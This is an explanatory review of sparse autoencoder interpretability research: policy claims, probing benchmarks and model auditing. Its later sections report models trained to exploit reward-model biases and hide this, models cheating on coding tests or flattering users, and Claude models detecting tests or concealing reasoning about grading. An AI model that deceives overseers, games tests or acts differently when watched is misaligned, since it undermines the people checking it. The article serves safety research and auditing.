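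Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's SAE study of GPT-4, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". He was not responding to the firm, but his view is relevant because his research would have been some of the best evidence for its claim.

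By June 2024, both Carmack and Casado had admitted that the claim was false. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect", adding, "but I don't care much about that issue". *If Anyone Builds It* reports that Casado conceded the point when pressed. According to the book, there was no known attempt by the firm or any signatory to correct the record with either government.

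The journalist Garrison Lovely and a co-author returned to the subject in *Lies and deception*, an article about the firm's campaign against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. They reported that Casado still had the claim pinned to his Twitter timeline several months after retracting it. Neither he nor the firm responded to their request for comment.

Lovely and his co-author called the claim a lie. The admissions establish that it was false, but not that the people who made it knew so at the time. Carmack's explanation suggests carelessness, as does the stray reference to America in the British evidence. Cowen, an economist, may well have trusted others on a technical point. That excuse is much weaker for LeCun, who ran one of the world's largest AI research groups. It is also a poor excuse for the firm, because the sentence is worded differently in Casado's Senate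 statement and in the letter, so someone had read it closely enough to reword it but kept the false part.

### What the House of Lords committee concluded

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) did not adopt the firm's view in its report *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February, four months before the admissions. The committee explained that people typically call a model's process for reaching an answer a "black box" because they cannot always trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. It added that efforts were under way to improve this, and cited evidence from the charity Sense about Science.

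The committee also listed the difficulty of "interpreting black-box processes" among language models' current weaknesses, along with false statements, bias and trouble with multi-step tasks. For this list it cited submissions from Microsoft and Google, among others, although both companies had a commercial interest in making their models sound well understood. Because of these weaknesses, the committee was unsure how quickly anyone should use the models in areas such as critical national infrastructure. It thought interpretability and several other areas were highly likely to improve somewhat within three years.

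The committee quoted the firm's warning that large AI businesses must not be allowed to form a "government-protected cartel", and cited its evidence on the dangers of a market dominated by closed models. Some of the committee's conclusions would also have pleased the firm. It wanted the government to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy, and thought ministers had moved too far towards a narrow focus on AI safety. Neither the evidence it cited nor these conclusions depended on anyone having solved the black-box problem.

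Solving the black-box problem would not have removed all of the committee's concerns about open models. The committee noted that developers of these models have fewer options for recalling and fixing a harmful product. Even if researchers could fully explain a dangerous fault in an open model, they could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

### Who was to blame

In *EIS XIII*, Stephen Casper wrote that the way Anthropic presented its research "seems to have led to" a policy memo's claim that mechanistic interpretability was solved.

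One commenter assumed that Casper meant the a16z sentence and called the criticism unfair, because Anthropic's researchers had said clearly that the field was far from solved. The commenter quoted Olah's remark to the *New York Times* that lots of other challenges lay ahead, and a line from the Claude 3 Sonnet paper on how hard SAEs are to evaluate. Another commenter thought a16z was telling "bald faced lies to major governments" and had not been misled by Anthropic's hype.

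Casper called these points "basically fair", but still expected that unqualified sentences in the Claude 3 Sonnet paper contributed to such beliefs in government.

Both sides relied on statements made after the letter to Biden. Olah's remark, the line about evaluation and the sentences Casper criticised all date from May 2024, more than six months later. They show how Anthropic was describing its work by then, but they could not have misled or warned the people who wrote the letter.

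Anthropic's October 2023 announcement is the text that could have influenced the letter. Its forecast about engineering was too confident, and an investor might have concluded that a solution was close. But the post still described engineering as the "next primary obstacle", and it said only that the method had the potential to overcome the earlier one. A careful reader could not have concluded that the problem was already resolved for AI models in general.

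Most of the blame therefore belongs to the firm. There is no evidence that anyone who drafted the sentence had read Anthropic's research, and anyone who had would have needed to ignore most of it to write the sentence. Casper's concern is more convincing when applied to the audience. A legislator who had heard excited reports about researchers unlocking the black box would have had less reason to question the firm's claim. But in the one case where the legislators' own account is available, they heard from many other witnesses and still described the models as black boxes.

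### What interpretability researchers told customers and governments

Anthropic described the problem differently in an undated information sheet for businesses, written after the Golden Gate Claude demonstration of May 2024. It began by saying that a fundamental problem for AI safety is that "nobody understands how large language models work". Further down, it said the research was in its early stages and that there was "a lot to do" to make the techniques practical.

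In the sheet's sales pitch to businesses, under the heading "Regulatory Readiness", Anthropic said that its techniques "promise an audit trail" showing how a model reached a particular answer, and that this would matter most in heavily regulated industries such as financial services. SAE features alone cannot provide such a trail. If a customer asks why a bank's model turned down a loan, the bank needs to know which facts in the application affected the decision. A list of active features might show that the model had represented the customer's age or postcode, but not whether either affected the decision. Still, Anthropic presented the audit trail as a future capability, and contrasted it with the "black box" decisions that models "produce at present".

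The Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, which academic researchers later submitted to a US federal consultation, similarly states that "Currently, AI systems are black boxes". Its contributors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT. Casado had treated the black-box problem as solved and argued that overbearing regulation would put American leadership in AI at risk. The researchers also appealed to American leadership, but they called interpretability "the Key to AI Leadership", arguing that many ambitious uses of AI were impossible without it.

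## Tests against simpler methods and Google DeepMind's change of course

In an appendix to the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, Templeton and colleagues compared features with simple steering vectors, and the features mostly worked better. They took seven cases where steering with a feature had already worked, and where they could find the feature quickly from one or two examples with the concept and one or two without it. They made each vector from the same examples and tuned its strength by hand.

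In two cases, gender bias and agreement, the vector steered Claude about as well as the feature did. Only the feature worked in the other five, which covered secrecy, flattery, errors in code, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine.

The set-up favoured the features. The team included only cases where the feature had already succeeded, so a feature could match or beat the simpler method but never do worse. A vector made from one or two examples also captures every accidental difference between them. If one example is a line of film dialogue about secrecy and the other comes from a news report, the vector will point towards dialogue as well as secrecy. With hundreds of examples, these accidental differences mostly cancel out.

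Templeton and colleagues left open whether features had a practical advantage, because for most uses people might have more than a handful of examples, and simpler methods might then do as well or better. They expected features to be useful mainly for finding concepts nobody had thought to specify.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a much larger test. Their team had put a lot of effort into SAEs but could not tell how well they worked, because it had no list of a model's true concepts to check against. The team reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with ambitious goals, such as catching a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible. So it looked for a downstream task, one whose success anyone can measure without referring to interpretability.

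The team chose the task of detecting whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful. Other people cared about this problem, performance on it could be measured clearly, and SAEs seemed likely to have an advantage. A linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it can learn accidental patterns in its training data. If all the harmful examples happen to be commands and many of the harmless ones are questions, the probe may learn to detect commands. The team expected a probe restricted to a few SAE features to rely on concepts such as danger and violence instead, and therefore to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

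The researchers used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 similar ones for validation, and 3,850 "out-of-distribution" examples from other datasets. Some prompts disguised a harmful request to get past a model's safety training, and others put harmful-looking text inside a harmless task. The out-of-distribution examples included disguises and harmless tasks that did not appear in training. The researchers classified prompts by the user's intent, whether or not the model refused.

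The score, AUROC, is the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activations came from layer 20 of the instruction-following version of Gemma 2 9B.

| Probe | Training examples | Similar examples | Out-of-distribution examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.001 lower | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
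| The same, after finetuning the SAE on chats | 0.001 lower | 0.002 lower | 0.039 lower |
| About 20 SAE features | Near perfect | Near perfect | Distinctly worse |
| Best single SAE feature | Too weak to fit the data | Below the linear probe | Below the linear probe, though sometimes close after finetuning |

The team had predicted the opposite, expecting the linear probe to be the one at risk from accidental patterns. The probes with about 20 features did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but got worse on new ones, while the linear probe's performance barely dropped. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the linear probe did at such a complicated-sounding task.

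### What the SAE lost

The probes on the reconstruction were ordinary linear probes that took all of x̂, the SAE's approximation of the activations, as input. Their input left out only the reconstruction error, x − x̂, so their lower score can't come from picking too few features.

Removing the error barely lowered the score on familiar prompts. On new ones, the score fell to about 0.95, which means that the probe put about one pair of prompts in 20 in the wrong order, compared with one in 1,000 before. The most likely explanation is that the error, which the SAE had discarded, contained some of the information that identifies harmful intent. Familiar prompts probably contain many overlapping clues, so a probe can do without some of them, but fewer clues remain when the intent is disguised in a new way. The result isn't quite proof, because a probe trained on slightly altered activations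 might also learn a worse direction when the information is still there.

One possible cause was the SAEs' training text. Even the Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on general text formatted as user prompts, not on the model's replies in real conversations, so they might have missed concepts that matter mainly in chats. The team finetuned some SAEs on chats and trained others from scratch on chats alone. Both approaches helped by similar amounts, but finetuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. On the reconstruction test it recovered even less, about a fifth of the loss. Adding the probe's prompts to the chats made no significant difference, and neither did resetting some features to make room for new ones.

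The missing chats explain only part of the failure. Smith and colleagues suggested three other possible causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many features to express it. The SAE may have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly. It may also have features for accidental patterns that are as clean as its features for danger or violence, in which case limiting the number of features would not prevent reliance on those patterns. The team guessed that a mixture of these causes was responsible. Better training might fix badly learned concepts, but it would not reduce the number of features needed if harmful intent is itself complicated.

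SAEs did help before the test began. The researchers looked at which features best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, and one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. They then realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They also found other differences in formatting and removed them.

This counts in favour of SAEs and makes the main comparison somewhat unfair to them. Without the clean-up, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same accidental patterns and done worse on new prompts. The team wasn't sure it would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, unless it had read through the data.

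### A test on 113 datasets

A single task can happen to favor or disfavor a method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had run on the front page, whether a named athlete played basketball, and whether one sentence followed logically from another. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The study is not fully independent of Google DeepMind's, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

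The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations: logistic regression (the standard linear probe), logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, a method that copies the labels of the most similar examples, decision trees, and a small neural network. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

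Trying dozens of SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test will make SAEs look good through luck alone. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imitated someone with a practical job to do, who tries several methods on validation examples, picks the best, and then applies it to new data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added. The difference in the final score shows how much having SAEs as an option helps.

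With plenty of balanced data, adding the SAE probe as an option slightly lowered the average test score. The SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but some of those wins were due to chance and didn't carry over to the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help little here, since a linear probe already works well with enough data. They had hoped SAEs would help more in difficult conditions.

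| Condition | What changed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little data | From 1,024 training examples down to 2 | No average gain from adding SAEs |
| Unbalanced data | "Yes" examples made up from 5% to 95% of the total | No average gain from adding SAEs |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels corrupted | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Unfamiliar test data | Translated text, altered names or harder versions, on eight tasks | Logistic regression usually generalised better |

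One of the eight tasks shows how an SAE probe can fail on unfamiliar data. The task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", and the researchers translated the test sentences into French. A feature that seemed to represent mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was more active on the English than on any of the others, and it wasn't active on the French at all. A user couldn't have learned this from the feature's label. Anthropic had found many multilingual features in Claude, a different model, but evidently a user can't assume that a given feature is multilingual.

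### Gains that disappeared

Several times, Kantamneni and colleagues got a promising result for SAEs that shrank or vanished once they improved the baseline.

The first had come from Anthropic, where Trenton Bricken and others reported in October 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed linear probes at detecting misuse related to biology. They took each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread over many tokens. For a fair comparison, they also took the highest value of each number in the raw activations.

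Taking the maximum across tokens puts the baseline at a disadvantage, even though the same step is applied to the SAE features. Suppose a concept's strength is the first of two activations minus the second. A token with activations (2, 0) has the concept at strength 2, and a token with (0, 2) has it at −2. Taking the maximum of each activation gives (2, 2), and so a strength of 0. An SAE feature for the concept would have strengths of 2 and 0 on the two tokens, and taking the maximum would correctly give 2.

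Kantamneni and colleagues designed a better baseline that has two learned directions, q and v:

score = a₁(x₁·v) + a₂(x₂·v) + … + aₜ(xₜ·v)

Here x₁ to xₜ are the activations for each token. Each activation's product with v measures the concept at that token. The weights a₁ to aₜ add up to 1 and depend on the products with q, so q determines which tokens count most.

SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. On 60 of the datasets, chosen at random, SAE probes that used the whole prompt beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's own dataset, which may have been one of the few on which SAEs do better.

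The result was similar for finding faults in datasets. One of the 113 tasks was an established test of whether English sentences are grammatical. A feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and inspection showed that the labels were often wrong in these cases. When three large language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, their verdicts differed from the labels on 25%. In another dataset, of human and AI writing, one feature could separate the two fairly well but responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

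The researchers first made both discoveries with SAEs, but they could have made them with logistic regression. As with the SAE, most of the sentences that logistic regression confidently classified as ungrammatical, but that were labeled grammatical, were in fact ungrammatical. When the researchers ran the logistic regression classifier for AI writing over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

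The grammar feature kept one advantage in that it was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, probably because the baseline had learned some of the labelling errors. The existing websites for browsing SAE features also made this kind of investigation easier.

Kantamneni and colleagues called their study one rigorous data point, not a verdict on SAEs as a whole. They tried only one type of classifier for SAE probes but five for the baselines, and they acknowledged that more work on SAE probes might make them competitive. Gallifant and colleagues had reported that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets, though those baselines used only one token. The October 2026 survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* argues that the two findings need not conflict, because the studies also differed in their features, classifiers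 and ways of combining tokens. That is a fair point, but a linear probe is still a good first choice for someone who needs a detector today, because it takes less compute.

### Retests in 2026

Newer SAE designs have shown little improvement on these tests. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, from the original of October 2023 to one from December 2024, and found a slight upward trend that was too small to be statistically significant. Two newer variants had beaten older SAEs on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, but *Shaped SAEs* reported in October 2026 that they were only marginally better on the same 113 datasets.

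*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that SAE probes may work partly for reasons unrelated to what the SAE has learned. Its experiments include SAEs whose feature directions stay fixed at random values while the rest of the SAE trains. In one comparison, these SAEs explained only 27% of the variance in the activations, against 81% for a normal SAE. Yet a probe using the best single feature was 71% accurate with the random directions and 77% accurate with the learned ones. With five features, the figures were 78% and 87%. Training does help, but a decent score from one feature is weak evidence that the SAE has found the right concept, because some of the thousands of random directions will line up with almost any concept.

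The case for SAEs when examples are scarce has also weakened. Developers who want to catch a rare behaviour may have only a handful of examples, much as in Anthropic's appendix, but they will have thousands of examples of normal behaviour. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tested probes in that situation, on spam and on dishonest answers. With one to ten examples of spam, adding 1,750 ordinary emails raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045, compared with training on equal numbers of each. For dishonest answers, using 340 honest ones raised it by 0.055. Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is an easy concept for a modern model, so the method might not work on subtler kinds of misbehaviour.

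### Why Google DeepMind changed its priorities

Smith and colleagues found their own probing results disheartening, but said those results alone would not have changed the team's plans. Other groups had reached similar conclusions at about the same time. AxBench had found that SAEs steered models badly, and another study had found SAEs worse than simpler methods at removing knowledge about bioweapons. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour, one of the uses the 2024 announcements had suggested.

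SAEs succeeded mostly on narrow or contrived tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a compact notation for searching text). The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find cases where they beat the alternatives. It also worried about known defects, such as absorption and features that miss instances of the concept they appear to represent.

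Smith and colleagues also noticed a problem with the usual interpretability score for SAEs. It is an average over all features, so a feature that is active once in a million tokens counts as much as one that is active on every tenth token. Suppose an SAE had 100,000 features, of which 96,000 each recognised one rare pair of words and the other 4,000 were unreadable but did all the rebuilding of the activations. Its average score would be excellent, although most of the features active on a typical sentence would be unreadable. The team recommended also calculating an average that weights each feature by how often it is active.

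The Google DeepMind team concluded that SAEs were "unlikely to be a magic bullet" and speculated that researchers in the field had "over-invested" in them. It decided to stop prioritizing basic research on SAEs, at least for the time being. But it also wrote, "We do not think that SAEs are useless", and planned to keep them as one tool among several. It was most hopeful about using them to investigate mysterious failures in models. It advised researchers still improving SAEs to worry less about reconstruction scores and more about what was going wrong on practical tasks.

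The team's expectations changed more than its claims. In April 2024 it was unsure how useful SAEs would be for safety, though when it later announced Gemma Scope, it spoke of better protection against jailbreaks and deception. In its first serious test of that kind, probes, an older method that needs much less compute, were almost perfect. Nanda later told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

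The team continued to make SAEs, releasing the Gemma Scope 2 collection in December 2025. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), cited a "surge of recent work using SAEs" to study how models carry out complicated behaviour as the reason. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeated that basic research on SAEs was no longer a priority.

### Whether detection was the right test

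Some researchers thought Google DeepMind had drawn the wrong conclusion from its experiment. Sam Marks of Anthropic argued that even a perfect SAE might not make probes generalise better. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find those concepts. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the features and remove the irrelevant ones, because that would make use of their interpretability.

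Nanda replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can find it and SAEs can't. He would have been happy if SAEs had done only slightly worse than probes, but he thought the size of the gap showed that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He said members of his team disagreed about how much weight to give this one experiment.

A commenter in the same discussion objected that the test started from a human definition of harm, whereas the appeal of SAEs is that they might find the model's own concepts. Claude or Gemma might have a notion of harm that agrees with ours 98% of the time. A linear probe trained on human labels would learn our notion, so it could outscore an SAE that had correctly learned the model's. The commenter suggested testing how well SAEs predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request.

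This is a good objection, and the harmful intent study can't rule it out. But *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids the problem by using artificial data, in which the researchers choose the concepts and know exactly when each is present. Linear probes for the 4,096 most common concepts had an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. The SAE did worse even though it was tested on the data's real concepts and not somebody's approximation of them. The probes' higher score is unsurprising, because they had the enormous advantage of correct labels on two million lists of activations. But the result shows that SAEs can trail probes even without a mismatch between human and machine concepts. The ICML conference version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports worse results on its own artificial data, where three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of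 the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer a different defence. They accept that SAEs often lose to simpler methods when the job is to act on a concept someone has already named, such as detecting harmful requests or making a model talk about a bridge. They argue that SAEs are much better suited to discovering unknown concepts. For instance, a publisher might want to know what makes people click on headlines. The publisher has no labelled examples to train a probe on, because nobody knows yet what the labels should be.

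Researchers can use an SAE to generate hypotheses about, for example, why some headlines are more popular than others. They look for features that are more active on the popular headlines and describe those features in words, which gives them hypotheses such as "headlines about protests attract more readers." Peng and colleagues report that in one study this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model or counting common phrases did.

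Bad features also do less harm in discovery than in detection. If a feature for protests misses half the headlines about protests, a detector built on it will miss them too. But a researcher who only wants a hypothesis can get one from the feature, then set the feature aside, have people or a language model label every headline, and check whether the pattern holds. The low sensitivity that Anthropic found in July 2024 would therefore be tolerable in discovery, though it would be a serious fault in a monitor.

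The distinction fits most of the evidence, including the question marks that Google DeepMind found in its data. It's also close to what Templeton and colleagues had said in their appendix about the value of features. It gives less support to the hope of monitoring models for lies or requests for weapons, because people can name those concepts in advance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider such problems the most important.

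Researchers can also make discoveries with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found the faults in their datasets with logistic regression as well, once they knew to look. The remaining advantage of SAEs in that work was that they split the differences between two sets of examples into many features, so a researcher might notice the second or third most important pattern as well as the first. Logistic regression combines all the differences into a single direction.

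## Later uses of sparse autoencoders and revised goals for interpretability

If SAEs are best at finding things nobody thought to look for, they should help someone who suspects a fault in a model but doesn't know what it is. In March 2025, Anthropic published an exercise that came close to testing this. Some of its researchers planted a hidden objective in a version of Claude, and four teams who knew nothing about the objective tried to find it.

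### The hidden objective

The objective involved reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how the researchers taught Claude about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit these biases to get high scores, and to conceal this when anyone asked.

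The three teams that had the model's weights and samples of its training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The researchers also used SAEs to find features that were active when the model was pursuing its objective, even when it was answering innocent questions.

The summary of a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours describes this as a success for SAEs because teams that had them won. Nanda himself, quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, says that some teams had SAEs and some didn't, most teams found the goal, and a team with SAEs won. It is hard to tell how much the SAEs contributed, because the successful teams also had training data, which the losing team lacked, and four teams are too few to separate the two effects.

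AI agents can repeat the exercise many times without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reported that a single agent solved it 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to solving it.

But the SAE in that experiment had the unusual advantage of being trained on the documents used to plant the biases. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that these were fake documents about a study at the University of Oxford. Agents succeeded with an SAE trained on them and failed with one trained on text that left them out. The SAE may therefore have been a complicated way of searching the training data.

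A company auditing its own model could train an SAE on the model's training data, but it could also just search that data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise in May 2026 with a newer agent. When the agent could search only the early training text, which contained the fake documents, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. It did worse when it also had access to the later training data, because it mostly looked there. This time the SAE's training text contained none of the fake documents, and the SAE did not reliably help in any version of the test. It gave agents features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

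A replication on an open model was more encouraging. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B and found that simple prompting methods could not expose it. They then looked at the 20 most active features of an ordinary SAE, which had not been trained on the fake documents. One was active whenever the model exploited a bias, for example by recommending a film or writing a number with needless decimal places. This feature normally responded to technical subjects, including chemistry and machine learning. The researchers already knew the planted objective and were unsure whether the feature would have led anyone else to it.

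### A comparison on 56 models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which produced 56 models. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

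With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts for the investigator. One of these tools had the audited model continue pieces of plain text, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

SAEs did help in one case, which involved models that were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs on one such model. With an SAE, it succeeded in 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of government suggested what to ask about. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two prompting tools, and in 14 with a model trained to describe activations in words.

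In another case, the SAE provided a good clue, but the investigator used it poorly. The model under investigation cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. A feature for the format of competitive programming problems pointed towards this, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might have got more out of the same features.

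### Circuit tracing

Anthropic also published circuit tracing in March 2025, its main attempt to explain how a model gets from its input to its answer, which a list of features cannot do. The method relies on transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. An SAE learns to reconstruct the activations it receives, while a transcoder learns to predict the output of a layer's neurons from their input. Both use only a few active features at a time. Because a transcoder's features stand in for the neurons, researchers can calculate how much each feature contributes to those in later layers. They draw the contributions for a single prompt as an attribution graph.

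When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, it activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The Kobe Bryant example of 2024 had shown which features affected an answer, and the graph also showed how the features affected one another.

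Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who ran these experiments, said the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples were successes, and even in those the graphs captured only part of what the model was doing. The team also treated as given which earlier tokens each attention head attended to, so the graphs left out much of what attention does. They compared transcoder features with plain neurons, but did not test the method against a simpler one on a practical task.

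One of its best-known findings has held up with a different tool. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it represented the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found similar planning in the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 by translating its activations into text. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in that text, along with related words, and turned the difference between the two versions into a steering vector. Steering with it changed the rhyme about half the time.

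Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders as well as SAEs, so outside researchers can use it for similar work. It covers models with up to 27 billion parameters. Producing it took about 110 petabytes of storage, while Wiblin's interview summary gives 20 petabytes for the Gemma 2 SAEs. Because it is a set of tools, it is not evidence that SAEs outperform methods that need less compute.

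### Audits of new Claude models

Anthropic has also used these techniques on new models before releasing them, and reported the results in its public safety reports, called system cards. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no misbehaviour in its safety tests, partly because it could often tell that it was being tested. Nanda (2025) described how Anthropic dealt with this in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Researchers made an ordinary steering vector from two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and used it to make the model less likely to think it was being tested. They could then test the model again with less risk that it was behaving well because it thought it was being tested.

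The researchers also used SAEs in the audit to compare the model at different stages of training, and found that features for fake or suspicious situations had become stronger. SAEs are supposed to be good for this kind of discovery. But once the researchers knew what they wanted to suppress, they could do it with a pair of prompts.

In its 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that features related to panic and anxiety were active when the model repeatedly contradicted itself. In one example, it kept working out that the answer to a geometry problem was 24 and then writing 48. The model's written reasoning included "Oh god. OK, deep breath", so the features added little to what a reader could already see.

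The audit also produced a more useful discovery, though not with an SAE. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' text translations suggested that the model had taken small cues as signs that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The team later used the same method on Claude Mythos Preview and found that the model was considering how its work would be graded but not mentioning this in its answers.

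### Tools that replace the list of features

The translations came from a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Like an SAE, it compresses activations and then reconstructs them, but the compressed form is text. One copy of the language model writes a description of the activations, and a second copy reconstructs them from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

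In the hidden-objective exercise, agents with an NLA could find the answer without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The team had built the NLA from a copy of the audited model, so the NLA started with what that model had learned from the fake documents. A company could do the same with its own models.

NLA descriptions also include false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a specific source that the text didn't mention. The general subject of a description is more reliable than its details, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. NLAs take a lot of compute to run, because each list of activations needs a description of about 500 tokens. SAEs and linear probes are still more practical for checking every token of a long training run.

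In July 2026, Anthropic introduced another tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). It does not depend on SAEs. The technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses SAE features in some side experiments, but researchers calculate the lens from the model itself:

J = average of (change in final activations ÷ small change in h)

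token probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the list of activations at some layer, and J is the average effect of a small change in h on the final activations. If both were single numbers, and raising h by 0.01 raised the final activation by 0.03 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, the ratios would be 3 and 1, and J would be 2. In a real model, J is a table of such averages over 1,000 prompts, including effects on later tokens. The remaining steps are the ones a model normally uses to turn its final activations into a prediction. Norm rescales the list, W gives every token a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranking of the words that h generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

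The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Each J-lens direction is already labeled with a word, so researchers don't have to work out a name from examples, as they do for SAE features. But the basic lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token.

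The J-lens also describes only a small part of the activations, since combinations of up to about 25 of its directions account for at most 10% of the variance. That part seems to matter a lot for what the model can report. The researchers asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and then swapped in the representation of another one. The replacement was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the part the J-lens can describe, and in 5% when they swapped only the rest.

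In the model with the planted objective, the J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of answers, even to unrelated questions. It showed neither word in a normal model. The researchers also tried the logit lens, an older and simpler method that leaves out J, and it showed neither word in the model with the planted objective.

The comparison with SAEs was closer. The researchers gave an AI investigator six transcripts and 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had been representing in them. The investigator did modestly better with the J-lens than with SAEs on four claims and worse on one. It did about as well with the J-lens as with an NLA on four of the six transcripts. The correct answers came from earlier NLA results, so the test favoured NLAs and would have repeated any mistakes in those results.

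Anthropic asked Nanda for a public review, and in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* he wrote that the J-lens was about as useful as SAEs and easier to use. He expected SAEs to capture more of the important concepts, along with many more unimportant ones. He thought the J-lens was good for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour but less good for confirming them. A commenter had tested whether it could detect a small model secretly following hints, and it scored 0.746. A detector that only counted words in the transcript scored 0.690, and the difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

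Anthropic is still developing SAEs. Its June 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes a version that works on averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

### A target for 2027

In his April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer term, he hoped for a kind of MRI scan for AI, which he thought researchers could probably achieve within five to ten years. He worried that extremely powerful AI could arrive first.

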